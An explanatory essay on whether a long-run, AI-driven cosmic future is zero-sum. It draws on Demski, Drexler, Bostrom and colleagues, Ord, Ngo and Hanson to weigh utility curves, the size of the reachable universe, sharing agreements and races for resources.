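# Is a good long-run future zero-sum, and why do people compete for influence over it?

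## What zero-sum means, and how much there is to divide

The long-run future, as philosophers and AI researchers use the phrase, covers everything that a civilisation starting from Earth might do for as long as it lasts, including among other stars. Many people who write about it expect enormous wealth, because machines that outperform humans at nearly all work, including scientific research, would speed up growth and eventually give access to the matter and energy of other solar systems and galaxies. There might then be enough for almost everyone to have almost everything they want. Yet people who expect this wealth also compete hard for influence, meaning a share of control over how those resources are used.

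In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe a "cornucopia". For its size, they cite the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that cheap human-level machine intelligence would raise world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years. They also describe a race in which developers skimp on safety research and refuse delays because each wants to arrive first. It is puzzling that anyone would race for a share of something so abundant. The racers may be wrong to treat it as a contest, or some things may stay scarce even when others are plentiful. To tell which, we need to know what people are adding up when they call the future zero-sum or positive-sum, and how much of it there is.

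### Adding up acres, adding up value

Two heirs, Ana and Ben, inherit 100 acres. If they only draw a boundary, the division is zero-sum in land, because every acre Ana gains is one Ben loses. If they first drain a marsh together and end up with 120 usable acres, the interaction is positive-sum in land, because the total grew. If they go to court and sell 20 acres to pay the lawyers, it is negative-sum. These terms describe only the change in the total, so Ben can still lose from a positive-sum change. If Ana takes 90 of the 120 acres, he gets 30, fewer than the 50 he would have had from an even split of the original land.

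People can divide a fixed resource and all be nearly satisfied. Now suppose that Ana needs only ten acres, for a house and an orchard, and Ben needs only thirty, to graze sheep. The boundary is still zero-sum in acres, but Ana and Ben have hardly anything to fight about in terms of value, because many boundaries would give both of them everything they care about, with sixty acres to spare.

Abram Demski, in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, takes the point further than most people do. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, uses utilities, which are numbers that represent how strongly a player prefers one outcome or gamble to another. Different players' utilities have no common scale, because adding a constant to all of a player's numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, doesn't change that player's preferences.

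Demski's example is matching pennies. Alice and Bob each call heads or tails; Alice scores 1 if the calls match, and Bob scores 1 if they differ. The scores always sum to 1. If Alice's win is scored as 100 instead, she still wants the same things and plays the same way, but the scores now sum to 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins. The constant sum therefore depended on the scale chosen for each player's score. Adding Alice's utility to Bob's requires a further assumption about how to compare utility between people, which game theory doesn't supply.

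The conflict remains after rescaling. If Alice's payoffs are plotted against Bob's, the outcomes lie on a downward-sloping straight line, whatever units are used. Demski proposes calling such games "completely adversarial". The definition uses the economic idea of a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no such change is possible. In a completely adversarial game, every outcome is on the frontier, so any change that helps one player hurts the other. In most of life, many outcomes lie inside the frontier.

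Using "zero-sum" loosely can mislead people. Someone who hears that politics is zero-sum may conclude that whatever damages the other side must help their own, which is true only when the two sides' interests are completely opposed. Commenters on Demski's post suggest avoiding this mistake by specifying which quantity is meant. Politics is zero-sum in seats, because a parliament has a fixed number of them, but far from zero-sum in how well the country does. The commenters also note that "positive" and "negative" depend on a baseline. The heirs' lawsuit is negative-sum compared with a friendly split, but positive-sum compared with a rule that gives disputed estates to the state.

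The mathematician John Nash divided bargaining into two stages. Each side first commits itself to a threat, which it will carry out if the talks fail, and then each side makes its demands. The bargain as a whole may benefit both enormously. But Demski observes that if both expect to end up somewhere on the Pareto frontier, a better threat can only change where on the frontier they land, so the threat stage taken alone is completely adversarial. People who fully expect to strike a deal over a huge surplus can still have reason to fight for position beforehand.

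### Three curves

How much people conflict over dividing resources depends on how value rises as resources grow. Satiable values level off, so past some point more resources add almost nothing. Logarithmic values keep rising, but each tenfold increase in resources adds only the same amount of value as the one before. With linear values, twice the resources are always worth twice as much.

The table assumes a total one million times as large as what a party holds today. Each entry is the chance of getting everything at which the party would be indifferent between taking that gamble and receiving a guaranteed share. A party that loses the gamble stays at today's level. Defining the entries this way avoids comparing one person's utility with another's.

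| Guaranteed share of the total | Satiating | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 67% | 1% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 83% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 95% | 50% |

(With *r* for resources as a multiple of today's holding, the curves are *r*/(*r* + 100), log *r* and *r*. The 100 is an arbitrary choice; a larger one would make the first party harder to satisfy.)

Suppose a party is guaranteed 1% of the total and can gamble it for a chance at the whole. With linear values, it would accept any chance better than 1%, but with logarithmic values, it would need a chance better than two in three.

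Suppose two equally strong parties can either fight for everything, at even odds, or split it evenly. Fighting gives each a 50% chance of the whole. Splitting gives each of two satiable parties 99.99% of the value of having everything, and each of two logarithmic parties 95%, so for both pairs it is a large Pareto improvement on fighting. Two linear parties each get 50% from splitting, the same as the expected value of fighting, so their only reason to prefer peace is the damage that fighting does. On a graph of the two parties' utilities, the frontier for the first two pairs bulges outward, towards the corner where both have everything. The linear pair's frontier is a straight line, which is Demski's completely adversarial case.

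A party with satiable values and a party with linear values can both get most of what they want. If the satiable party gets 1% of the resources and the linear party gets the rest, each gets 99% of the value it would get from having everything. So a fixed stock of resources is zero-sum in value only between parties whose values are all linear, who want different things, and who have nothing else to offer one another. However, parties that care about outranking each other, or about what the other does with its share, can conflict whether their values are linear or satiable. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that a fully developed future is ultimately a contest over shares. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the value most people place on wealth and power levels off fairly quickly as they get more.

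The curves look much alike over small stakes. Someone with £10,000 and logarithmic values will regard a sure £50 and an even chance of £100 as about equally good, just as someone with linear values would. The curves diverge when the stakes are enormous compared with what people already have, so it matters how much there is to divide.

### How much there is

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Estimates of it assume technological maturity, meaning that productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom and colleagues put the endowment at 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, enough for roughly 10^35 biological human lives or, if minds can run on computers, at least 10^58 digital ones.

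For the stars, they rely on *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which examines what known physics permits and what a future civilisation could plausibly build. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature already does and to automate any task. On those assumptions, a small self-copying machine looks feasible, since a one-gram acorn already does something similar using sunlight and soil. They settle on a replicator of 30 grams, with 500 tons as a cautious upper bound. The replicator would land in another galaxy, build copies of itself from local material and send them to neighbouring stars.

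Stopping is the difficult part, because a fixed launcher at home can accelerate the probe, but the probe has to carry its own rocket to slow down. They calculate that a fission rocket could bring the replicator to rest from 50% of the speed of light, a fusion rocket from 80% and an antimatter rocket from 99%. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would supply the energy for the launches. They propose to build it by taking Mercury apart, which would take about 31 years once automatic factories can build more factories. Even the fusion probes, the version that needs the most energy, would need only about six hours of the swarm's output to send a pair of probes towards every reachable galaxy. With the 500-ton replicator, the launches would take 11,400 years of output, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

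The number of reachable galaxies depends steeply on travel speed. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 116 million at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. If every galaxy had 250 billion stars, their figure for the Milky Way, the total would be between 3 × 10^19 and 10^21 stars. Bostrom and colleagues quote a range ten to thirty times lower, which would fit if an average galaxy held ten to twenty-five billion stars.

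The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives a much higher estimate of about 20 billion galaxies, with 10^21 to 10^23 stars. Much of the difference arises because Ord counts everything that a signal at the speed of light could reach from here, starting now, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast and are slowed by the expansion of space. Ord estimates that this slowing can reduce the distance reached by up to half, which would reduce the volume to an eighth.

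The number of lives those stars could support is much less certain than the number of stars. The biological estimate needs only modest assumptions. If one star in ten had a planet that could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each person lived a century, 10^20 stars would support 10^35 lives. To get the digital estimate, one assumes that collectors capture most of each star's light, calculates how much computing that energy could power, and divides by the computing a human mind would need over a lifetime. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^23, which is far larger than the disagreement about the number of stars, and the choice between them depends on whether a computation can be a person.

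It is also unclear how much of the endowment anyone could use. Ord notes that 98% of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread thinly between the galaxies. But stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter that falls into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy, so a civilisation that learned to exploit black holes would have far more energy than in estimates based on starlight.

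### Why it is finite

The limit comes from the expansion of space. Galaxies outside the Milky Way's small cluster are moving away from us. In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion is accelerating and will eventually double distances every 12 billion years. Light that leaves Earth today will therefore never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can see are within that distance.

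Every year, the sphere shrinks and about three more galaxies, or one part in five billion of the total, move permanently out of reach. Ord points out that a year's wait would make up for this loss if it raised the chance of success by the same fraction, and that even waiting ten million years would lose only about 0.2%. So the shrinking sphere would not explain a race in this century. If there is a reason to hurry, it comes from rivals, or from wanting the benefits within one's own lifetime.

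Distance also limits what an owner can do with a share. Only about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies are close enough for anything sent there to come back, even at the speed of light. In about 150 billion years, the Milky Way's group of about 55 galaxies will be cut off from all the others. Someone who only wants more happy lives to exist, wherever they are, can use all 20 billion galaxies, but gathering resources in one place is possible with at most a tenth of them.

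All this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. The evidence for that has shifted back and forth. In 2025 DESI, a survey instrument on a telescope in Arizona, mapped nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with other measurements, the map suggested that dark energy is weakening. Science Times' *Weakening Dark Energy and DESI Galaxy Maps* (2026) explained in April that the expansion would still be accelerating, though less strongly, and Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that it is still accelerating. By August, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), a newer result had shifted part of the evidence back towards a constant density. In November Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quoted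 the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, Catherine Heymans, as "very convinced" that the expansion departs from expectations. Schilling treats an eventual collapse of the universe as a remote possibility.

The size of the endowment depends less on the details of dark energy than one might fear. Ord classifies the possibilities by *w*, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. If the density is constant, *w* = −1. If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. Above −1/3, there is no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, but Ord doubts that this would bring unlimited resources, since most matter may have decayed before anyone reached it. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, consider endless material life implausible in any universe. Below −1, expansion would eventually tear even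 atoms apart, leaving much less time to use anything.

A more serious problem for the estimate is that other civilisations may reach these galaxies first. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the observable universe is empty of other civilisations. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that it probably isn't. If intelligent life has to pass several very unlikely steps, the chance of passing them all rises as a high power of the time available, so most civilisations should appear far later than humanity did, on planets of long-lived stars. They explain why humanity appeared so early by proposing that expanding civilisations eventually fill the universe, after which no new civilisation can arise in an empty region. They use the history of life on Earth to estimate the number of unlikely steps, and the date of humanity's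 appearance, which they assume is typical, to estimate how often expanding civilisations appear. Since nobody sees any in the sky, they infer that these civilisations expand very fast. In the fitted model, each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet another civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years.

That is a lot to conclude from one planet's history and an assumption of typicality. The empty sky is also weak evidence that we have no neighbours. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without visible signs, and Ord describes how a patient civilisation could stay hidden by delaying any activity others might detect. Neither argument shows that neighbours exist, but both make it harder to count on having the whole endowment to ourselves.

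In the worst case in Hanson and colleagues' range, there would be 100,000 galaxies to divide. If each had ten billion stars, ten billion people could have 100,000 stars each. Someone with satiable values would barely notice the difference between that and a larger share. For someone with linear values, even the best case, 30 million galaxies, would mean losing more than 99% of what the fastest probes could have reached.

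## The case that abundance removes most reasons to fight

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that a thousandfold growth in resources would be enough to make fighting pointless, even without access to other galaxies. He sketched the argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and developed it in a 2024 article with the same title. "Paretotopian" combines "Pareto" and "utopia," and Drexler uses it for futures that nearly everyone alive today would strongly prefer to the present. He claims that once rivals see such a future coming, even greedy ones will do better by aiming for a reasonable share than by trying to take nearly everything.

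### From a fixed total to a thousandfold one

Drexler starts with two actors, A and B, who divide a fixed total of resources, so whatever A gains, B loses. He then considers the value each actor gets from its resources, which he assumes is logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. If A raises its share from 50% to 90%, it gains 0.85 of a doubling, while B's share falls to 10%, a loss of 2.3 doublings. B loses more than A gains, but A doesn't bear that loss, so their interests remain directly opposed.

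If the total grows by half, to 1.5, both can gain. An even split gives each of them 0.75, a gain of a little under 0.6 of a doubling. But if A takes 90%, it gets 1.35 and B gets 0.15, less than a third of what B started with. For A, grabbing is still worth 0.85 of a doubling more than sharing evenly, which exceeds the whole gain from sharing. Drexler accepts that growth on this scale leaves plenty to fight about.

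With a total of 1,000, an even split gives each actor 500, or ten doublings of its original holding. If A takes 90% instead, it gets 900, which is the same 0.85 of a doubling more. That extra gain is now only about a twelfth of what A would gain from an even split. B would get the remaining 100, which is still 200 times its original holding.

Drexler thinks that AI could make the world economy a thousand times larger within the period that decision-makers plan for. Nobody has had to plan for growth this fast. At the 3.5% a year he gives as typical, the economy takes about 12 years to grow by 50% and 200 years to grow a thousandfold.

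### What a loser has to lose

Drexler writes that "greed brings risk". An actor that tries to take 90% provokes resistance and may fail, and the resulting conflict could destroy more than either side hoped to win.

Suppose A can either accept an even split of the 1,000 or fight. If it wins, it gets 900. If it loses, it keeps only the 0.5 it started with. With logarithmic values and a probability *p* of winning, A does better to fight when *p* log 900 + (1 − *p*) log 0.5 is greater than log 500. The break-even probability is log 1,000 divided by log 1,800, or about 92%. With linear values, it is 499.5 divided by 899.5, or about 56%. An actor with linear values therefore needs only a modest advantage, or a modest overestimate of its own strength, to prefer a fight.

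These figures depend heavily on what the loser ends up with. The table gives the break-even chance for several totals, first if the loser stays at 0.5 and then if it gets the tenth that the winner leaves.

| Total | Logarithmic, loser stays at 0.5 | Logarithmic, loser gets a tenth | Linear, loser stays at 0.5 | Linear, loser gets a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 73% | 29% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 73% | 53% | 50% |
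| 1,000 | 92% | 73% | 56% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 96% | 73% | 56% | 50% |

If the loser stays at 0.5, fighting becomes less attractive to an actor with logarithmic values as the total grows. If the loser instead gets a tenth of the total, growth makes no difference, because moving from 50% to 90% gains 0.85 of a doubling and falling from 50% to 10% loses 2.3 doublings at any scale. The 92% figure therefore depends on A forfeiting the thousandfold gain from sharing if it fights and loses. If A could attempt a grab, fail, and still collect its half, any chance of success would be enough to justify the attempt.

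Two of Drexler's reassurances therefore conflict. He points out that in a thousandfold expansion, even a very greedy division leaves everyone far better off than today. But the better off the loser is, the less A risks by fighting. Two equally matched actors with logarithmic values would still share, because 73% is well above their even odds of winning, but they would have the same reason to share a total of 1. Abundance itself prevents a fight only if each side believes it would lose most of the new wealth by starting one.

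Drexler acknowledges part of this problem in a footnote. He notes that the logarithmic model values going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 the same as going from $100 million to $200 million, yet most people would be far more motivated by the first. He concludes that the value people place on an outcome depends on their starting point when they consider it, and that his argument requires decision-makers to face the whole expansion as, in effect, a single step.

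If he is right about the psychology, people's values level off faster than a logarithm, and the case for sharing is much stronger than it is with the logarithmic values in Drexler's diagrams. On the satiating curve from the earlier table, when the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90% instead of half raises an actor from 91% of the maximum possible value to 95%. When the total grows a millionfold, taking 90% raises the actor only from 99.99% to 99.994%, and almost any loss from fighting outweighs that gain.

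The assumption that the expansion comes in a single step is harder to accept. A thousandfold expansion could instead come as seventeen expansions of 50%, with a new division each time. An actor that thought only about the current round would then face the 41% threshold seventeen times. Looking further ahead would help, because an actor that fights now could lose out on the later rounds too. But that takes foresight, and there may be no time for extended deliberation, warns Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which lists the allocation of newly valuable resources in space among the challenges of rapid AI progress.

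### Status and security

Drexler thinks growth can soften competition over status, though not end it. The rich could keep their lead while poverty disappeared. In his talk, billionaires build starships while the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft". But he concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem however abundant resources become.

Security matters even to people who don't care about rank. If A has 900 and B has 100, B stays rich only as long as A leaves it alone. Drexler's argument therefore also depends on what he calls defensive stability, in which advanced AI lets states build defences so effective, and so clearly unsuited to attack, that one side's wealth needn't threaten the other. He presents this as feasible but says it needs more investigation. Without such defences, B has reason to fight over the split even if 100 would satisfy all its other wants.

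In his 2025 article *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler gives illustrative payoffs for two great powers choosing whether to cooperate or seek domination. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek it, each may end up with 100 or −100. He says informed, rational states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other, but that they don't at present because they think defensive stability is infeasible.

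The argument depends heavily on this confidence. A state certain that its rival would cooperate could get 100 by seeking domination, five more than by cooperating in return. A state that expected its rival to seek domination would also do better to compete than to accept −100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The verification systems that Drexler proposes could change the choice. If a rival can detect a bid for domination in time to answer it, the bid becomes a gamble between 100 and −100, which beats a certain 95 only if the chance of winning exceeds 97.5%. Drexler also notes that the five-point gap counts only material welfare and "may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary".

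*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no state can justifiably be that confident of winning. Governments can't predict which research directions will succeed, and they don't know what their rivals have built or stolen. The paper cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. But uncertainty keeps the peace only while it lasts, because a side that came to believe it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

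### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

Bostrom and colleagues use the same uncertainty to argue for sharing. They borrow the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own place in it. With advanced AI, they point out, people really are partly behind such a veil, since nobody is sure who will create it, or when or where. Because extra wealth eventually adds little for most people, they would benefit from something like an insurance scheme that redistributed some of the winner's gains.

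The benefit of insurance can be enormous. Suppose ten parties hold 1 unit each, and one of them, chosen at random, will end up with 10,000 while the rest stay at 1. To a party with logarithmic values, this lottery is worth the same as a guaranteed 2.5 units, whereas an agreement to split the winnings evenly would give it about 1,000. A party with linear values would consider the lottery and the split equally good, so it would have no reason to insure.

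As a front-runner emerges, the parties also become less uncertain about who will win. In the same example, a party with logarithmic values and a 50% chance of winning would accept a guaranteed 100 units, or 1% of the prize. At a 90% chance, it would want about 4,000 units, or 40%. The likely losers would have to concede more as the front-runner's chances improved, so the best time to reach an agreement is early.

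An early agreement is useful only if the winner keeps it, and after winning, self-interest alone gives it no reason to share its gains. Bostrom and colleagues warn that existing agreements might weaken in a period of rapid change, and they want institutions to remain stable enough for people to benefit from deals made before the winner was known. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, describes an arrangement that wouldn't depend on the winner sharing its gains later. The United States and China would set up a joint laboratory and split the computing power used to run AI models roughly equally, so that neither could dominate the other.

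Bostrom and colleagues extend the insurance argument from wealth to power. They suggest that most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They also offer a reason for sharing that would hold even if people already knew how they would fare. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk that it goes catastrophically wrong, so fairness requires that she get some of the benefit if it goes well. The insurance argument, unlike this one, appeals even to people who care only about themselves.

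### What 5% would buy

To show how cheap generosity could become, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large world output would have to be for 5% of it to give every human $40,000 a year. For the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, the incomes would cost about $300 trillion a year, so world output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. That is 75 times its 2017 level at market exchange rates, or about 50 times after adjusting for price differences between countries. In 2017, the same programme would have cost more than three times world output, and 5% of output would have paid each person about $530 a year.

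An increase of 50 to 75 times is about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take 210 years. Robin Hanson argues that once human-level machine intelligence exists, in the form of emulated human brains, the economy could double every year or even every month. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

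Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the case for a basic income would be stronger than it is today, because the payments would be larger, they would take a smaller percentage of output, and it would matter much less if people stopped working. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* lists Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among the idea's prominent supporters, but treats how a state would fund it as a separate question.

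The calculation also assumes a constant population. If people can copy digital minds, and each copy has a claim to the same income, the number of claimants could grow as fast as the economy or faster. If the population grew 75-fold along with output, 5% would again be worth about $530 a head. Bostrom and colleagues expect that societies would have to limit the creation of new minds or risk seeing average income fall to near subsistence. One rule they suggest would require anyone who wants to create a mind to first set aside enough money to support it. Abundance per person therefore depends on a political decision about how many minds to allow, however much the economy grows.

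### Why zero is different

Bostrom and colleagues use "epsilon-magnanimity" for a very small but guaranteed amount of generosity. If a poor state gave away 0.1% of its output, few lives would change, but an extremely rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life with the same share. For the rich state, raising the share to 1% or 10% might matter much less than making sure it isn't zero.

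The satiating curve shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the total grows a millionfold and everyone outside the ruling group depends on its gifts. If the group is certain to give away 0.1%, the others get 91% of the value they would get from having everything. If it is equally likely to give 10% or nothing, the average gift is fifty times as large, but the expected value to the others is only about half of what they would get from having everything. People today might sensibly try to raise the average level of altruism, but Bostrom and colleagues think that in a world of vast wealth it would be more important to reduce the chance that altruism is absent.

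They illustrate the same point with a planner who cares mostly about consumers and slightly about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the country grows richer, the cost of protecting animals becomes trivial relative to its wealth, so even a slight concern for them leads the planner to discourage factory farming, whereas a planner with no such concern would never do so.

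The argument covers only values that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy, and that people oppose, if at all, only because of the resources they use. A small budget can preserve an old forest, but it can't settle a dispute between people who want to practise a religion and people who want to suppress it.

It can also be hard to tell how small a share would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest exploring a bargain in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%, which might be 90% as good for humans as having everything. *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"* objects that they don't explain why, and notes that Bostrom had earlier doubted that wealth above a certain level would make so little difference to a human in a world with digital minds. The answer depends heavily on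 the curve. With the satiating curve, 0.01% is 90% as good as everything once total resources are about nine million times today's, but with logarithmic values they would have to be 10^40 times today's.

Present experience is not very reassuring about whether people will be even slightly generous without being pushed. A speaker in *Why UBI won't save us from AI* points out that 800 million people still live in extreme poverty, although helping them would be "fairly affordable". Defenders of the abundance view can reply that the cost is still large enough for governments to notice, and that it would keep falling as a fraction of wealth. That reply assumes that donors care at least a little. Some people would also object to the division itself. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, allows that the poor might live like kings but is still troubled that a few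 trillionaires could control most of the cosmic endowment.

If the dominant actor's generosity is exactly zero, further growth does nothing for anyone else. Rulers who cared nothing for their subjects have usually still had to give them something, because they needed workers and soldiers. Bostrom and colleagues expect advanced AI to replace nearly all human labour, and they warn that automated security could let a regime survive without public support. Such a ruler's subjects would have little to offer in exchange. If the ruler also had linear values, it would have a reason to take even the last 0.1%.

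Bostrom and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this. One is to ensure that any extremely powerful actor is at least slightly generous. The other is to have many actors with different values shape the future, each with some real influence. If each actor had a 10% chance of having no generosity, a single ruler would leave a 10% chance of disaster for everyone else. With three actors, the chance that none was generous would be one in a thousand if the chances were independent. They might not be, since actors who rose to power in the same way could share the same faults. Even so, someone whose wants are easily satisfied has good reason to care who holds influence, and to want some themselves, at least until they can count on a secure share.

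## The case that a fully developed future is a contest over shares

Drexler's argument for sharing concerns a period in which the total is still growing, while Richard Ngo considers what happens after that. People today can often gain without taking from each other, because someone can still breed a better crop or find a cheaper way to make steel. But Ngo argues that once a civilisation has got all the value it can out of the physical world, the only thing left to compete over is how to distribute it. He therefore expects far more interactions to be zero-sum or negative-sum in value in the distant future than today.

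### After the last beneficial trade

Imagine several owners have divided the whole reachable universe among themselves. Each has turned its territory into whatever it values most, perhaps happy minds in one region and gigantic sculptures in another. Science is complete, so no owner can get more out of a galaxy than it already does.

These owners could still gain from trade. Minds of different designs may have different talents, and if one is better at mathematics and another at engineering, both gain by specialising. Ten neighbours may also gain by pooling their territory, if one computer the size of ten galaxies does slightly more with each unit of energy than ten separate ones. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists differences in taste that would remain even when technology was complete. One group may want rocky planets to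 live on while another wants only raw matter, and one may treasure our solar system while another doesn't care where its resources are. Patient groups can also lend to impatient ones, and groups that tolerate risk can insure cautious ones against risks that no technology removes, such as the chance that aliens already hold a distant galaxy.

But the owners can collect each of these gains only once. Once the shared computer reaches its most efficient size, making it bigger gains them nothing. After they have swapped planets, each holds the ones it prefers. They could also sign contracts for every delivery until the last star burns out, including insurance that pays if a galaxy turns out to contain aliens. Goods would still change hands, but the owners would have no new bargains to make.

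According to the Forethought essay, superintelligent delegates would probably find deals with very little effort and might be able to make contracts unbreakable. The owners might therefore strike their last mutually beneficial bargain long before anyone reached most of the galaxies it covered.

The argument assumes that separate owners with separate aims remain. If they merged into a single agent, there would be no distribution to argue about.

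### Any efficient outcome looks like this

Ngo's conclusion is right, but it is close to being true by definition. When no mutually beneficial trade remains, the parties are on the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Ana and Ben would reach the same point once they had drained their marsh, swapped orchard land for pasture and agreed on a boundary. The conclusion follows from efficiency, regardless of what the parties are dividing. Complete technology matters only because it stops the frontier from moving outwards again.

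Suppose two civilisations hold 100 galaxies each, and each galaxy yields one unit of computing. If they build a shared computer that raises the yield by half, each gets 150 units instead of 100. After that, one can have 160 only if the other has 140. Dividing the 300 units is zero-sum, although building the shared computer benefited both civilisations.

Neither side necessarily gains by fighting. If a war would destroy 40% of the computing, the winner would get 180 units and the loser nothing. A civilisation with linear values should then prefer its secure 150 units unless its chance of winning is above 83%. If it could seize the other's half undamaged, any chance above 50% would be enough. We can't tell from Ngo's argument which case to expect, because that depends on how easily an owner can defend what it has.

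Parties with satiable values would have little to fight over even on the frontier. For others, the argument is more worrying, because the prospect of a peaceful, fully developed future could itself be a reason to compete now, before ownership settles. If a share will last as long as the stars do, and no later discovery can make up for a small one, starting with a larger one is worth a lot. A party with linear values that raises its final share from 50% to 51%, for example, gets 2% more value for the rest of time.

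### Why agreement may not last

People would have much less to compete for if they all wanted the same thing done with the galaxies. Two people who both want as many happy lives as possible, and don't care whose lives they are, have no reason to mind which of them owns a star. People today already widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, which might suggest that humanity is most of the way to agreeing on what to do with the galaxies.

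The Forethought essay doubts that agreement on goods such as health and wealth will extend to what the best future is, because these goods are useful for almost any aim. Someone who thinks that only pleasant experience matters will want to cure malaria, and so will someone who thinks a good life means getting what one wants. Once everyone is healthy and rich, they will have to decide what to use their health and wealth for. The first person might favour a state of undifferentiated bliss in which hardly anyone has preferences any more, which the second might regard as close to worthless. If each listed improvements to the world in order of priority, the top entries would match. Further down, the lists would diverge, until the best future on one ruled out the best future on the other.

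People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Even two people who both arrived at classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If they had nearly unlimited power to optimise, a slight disagreement could lead each to regard the other's galaxies as mostly wasted.

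Some of today's agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Parties who no longer needed each other's approval might feel less of this pressure.

One objection is that values across the world have moved closer together over the past two centuries, mostly towards liberal and democratic ones. The essay answers that this could be an accident of which countries industrialised first, or could have happened because those values suit economies that depend on educated workers. Neither cause would keep bringing values closer once machines did the work. Both explanations are plausible, but so is the simpler one that people learned something. The image of the two walkers also assumes that nothing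 pulls them towards the same place, which is the point in dispute. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, reflection could bring people's values closer. The essay replies that such truths might strike most people as alien, and that people could believe them without acting on them.

Parties can disagree without being enemies. Their disagreement means that each would rather hold a galaxy than see another hold it, but they can still respect a boundary. They can also look for a moral trade, an exchange that each accepts because it thinks the trade improves the world.

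### Burning what they race for

So far, the parties have been dividing resources that somebody already owns. Most of the cosmic endowment has no owner yet, and a race to claim these resources could use up a large share of them.

A simple model illustrates how much rivals can waste by competing. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each gets a share of it equal to its share of the total spending. A rival that spends *a* while the other spends *b* ends up with *V* × *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. If each does the best it can given what the other spends, both spend *V*/4. Together they use up half the prize's value to get an even split, which they could have agreed to without spending anything. With ten equal rivals, the total spent rises to 90% of the prize's value.

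Each of these rivals would welcome an agreement to spend less, but *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes a race that could eventually produce rivals who wouldn't. Hanson treats stars as oases in a desert. A probe, or "seed", lands at an oasis and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. He assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, especially against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, so whoever lands first keeps it. Settlers have different values, and colonies are free to act on them.

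Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. The colony then leaves *G* = *N*/*A* successors on average. If *G* is ten, some settlers can give up part of that growth for speed by launching sooner or aiming farther. They will pull ahead as long as they still leave at least one successor. The only settlers left at the front are therefore those who move as fast as possible while keeping *G* at 1.

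Suppose each colony of one type leaves ten successors and takes 1,100 years to settle the next oasis, ten light years away. Each colony of another type leaves one successor but takes only 1,000 years. After 1.1 million years, the faster type is 1,000 light years ahead and has had first choice of every oasis on the way. Settlers who stop to build something they value for its own sake fall behind in the same way, even if nobody attacks them.

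Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. The settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth and move on, leaving resources that take too long to exploit, which might include most of a star's light. Those who fall behind inherit the same priorities, so they try to catch up with the frontier instead of building a lasting civilisation.

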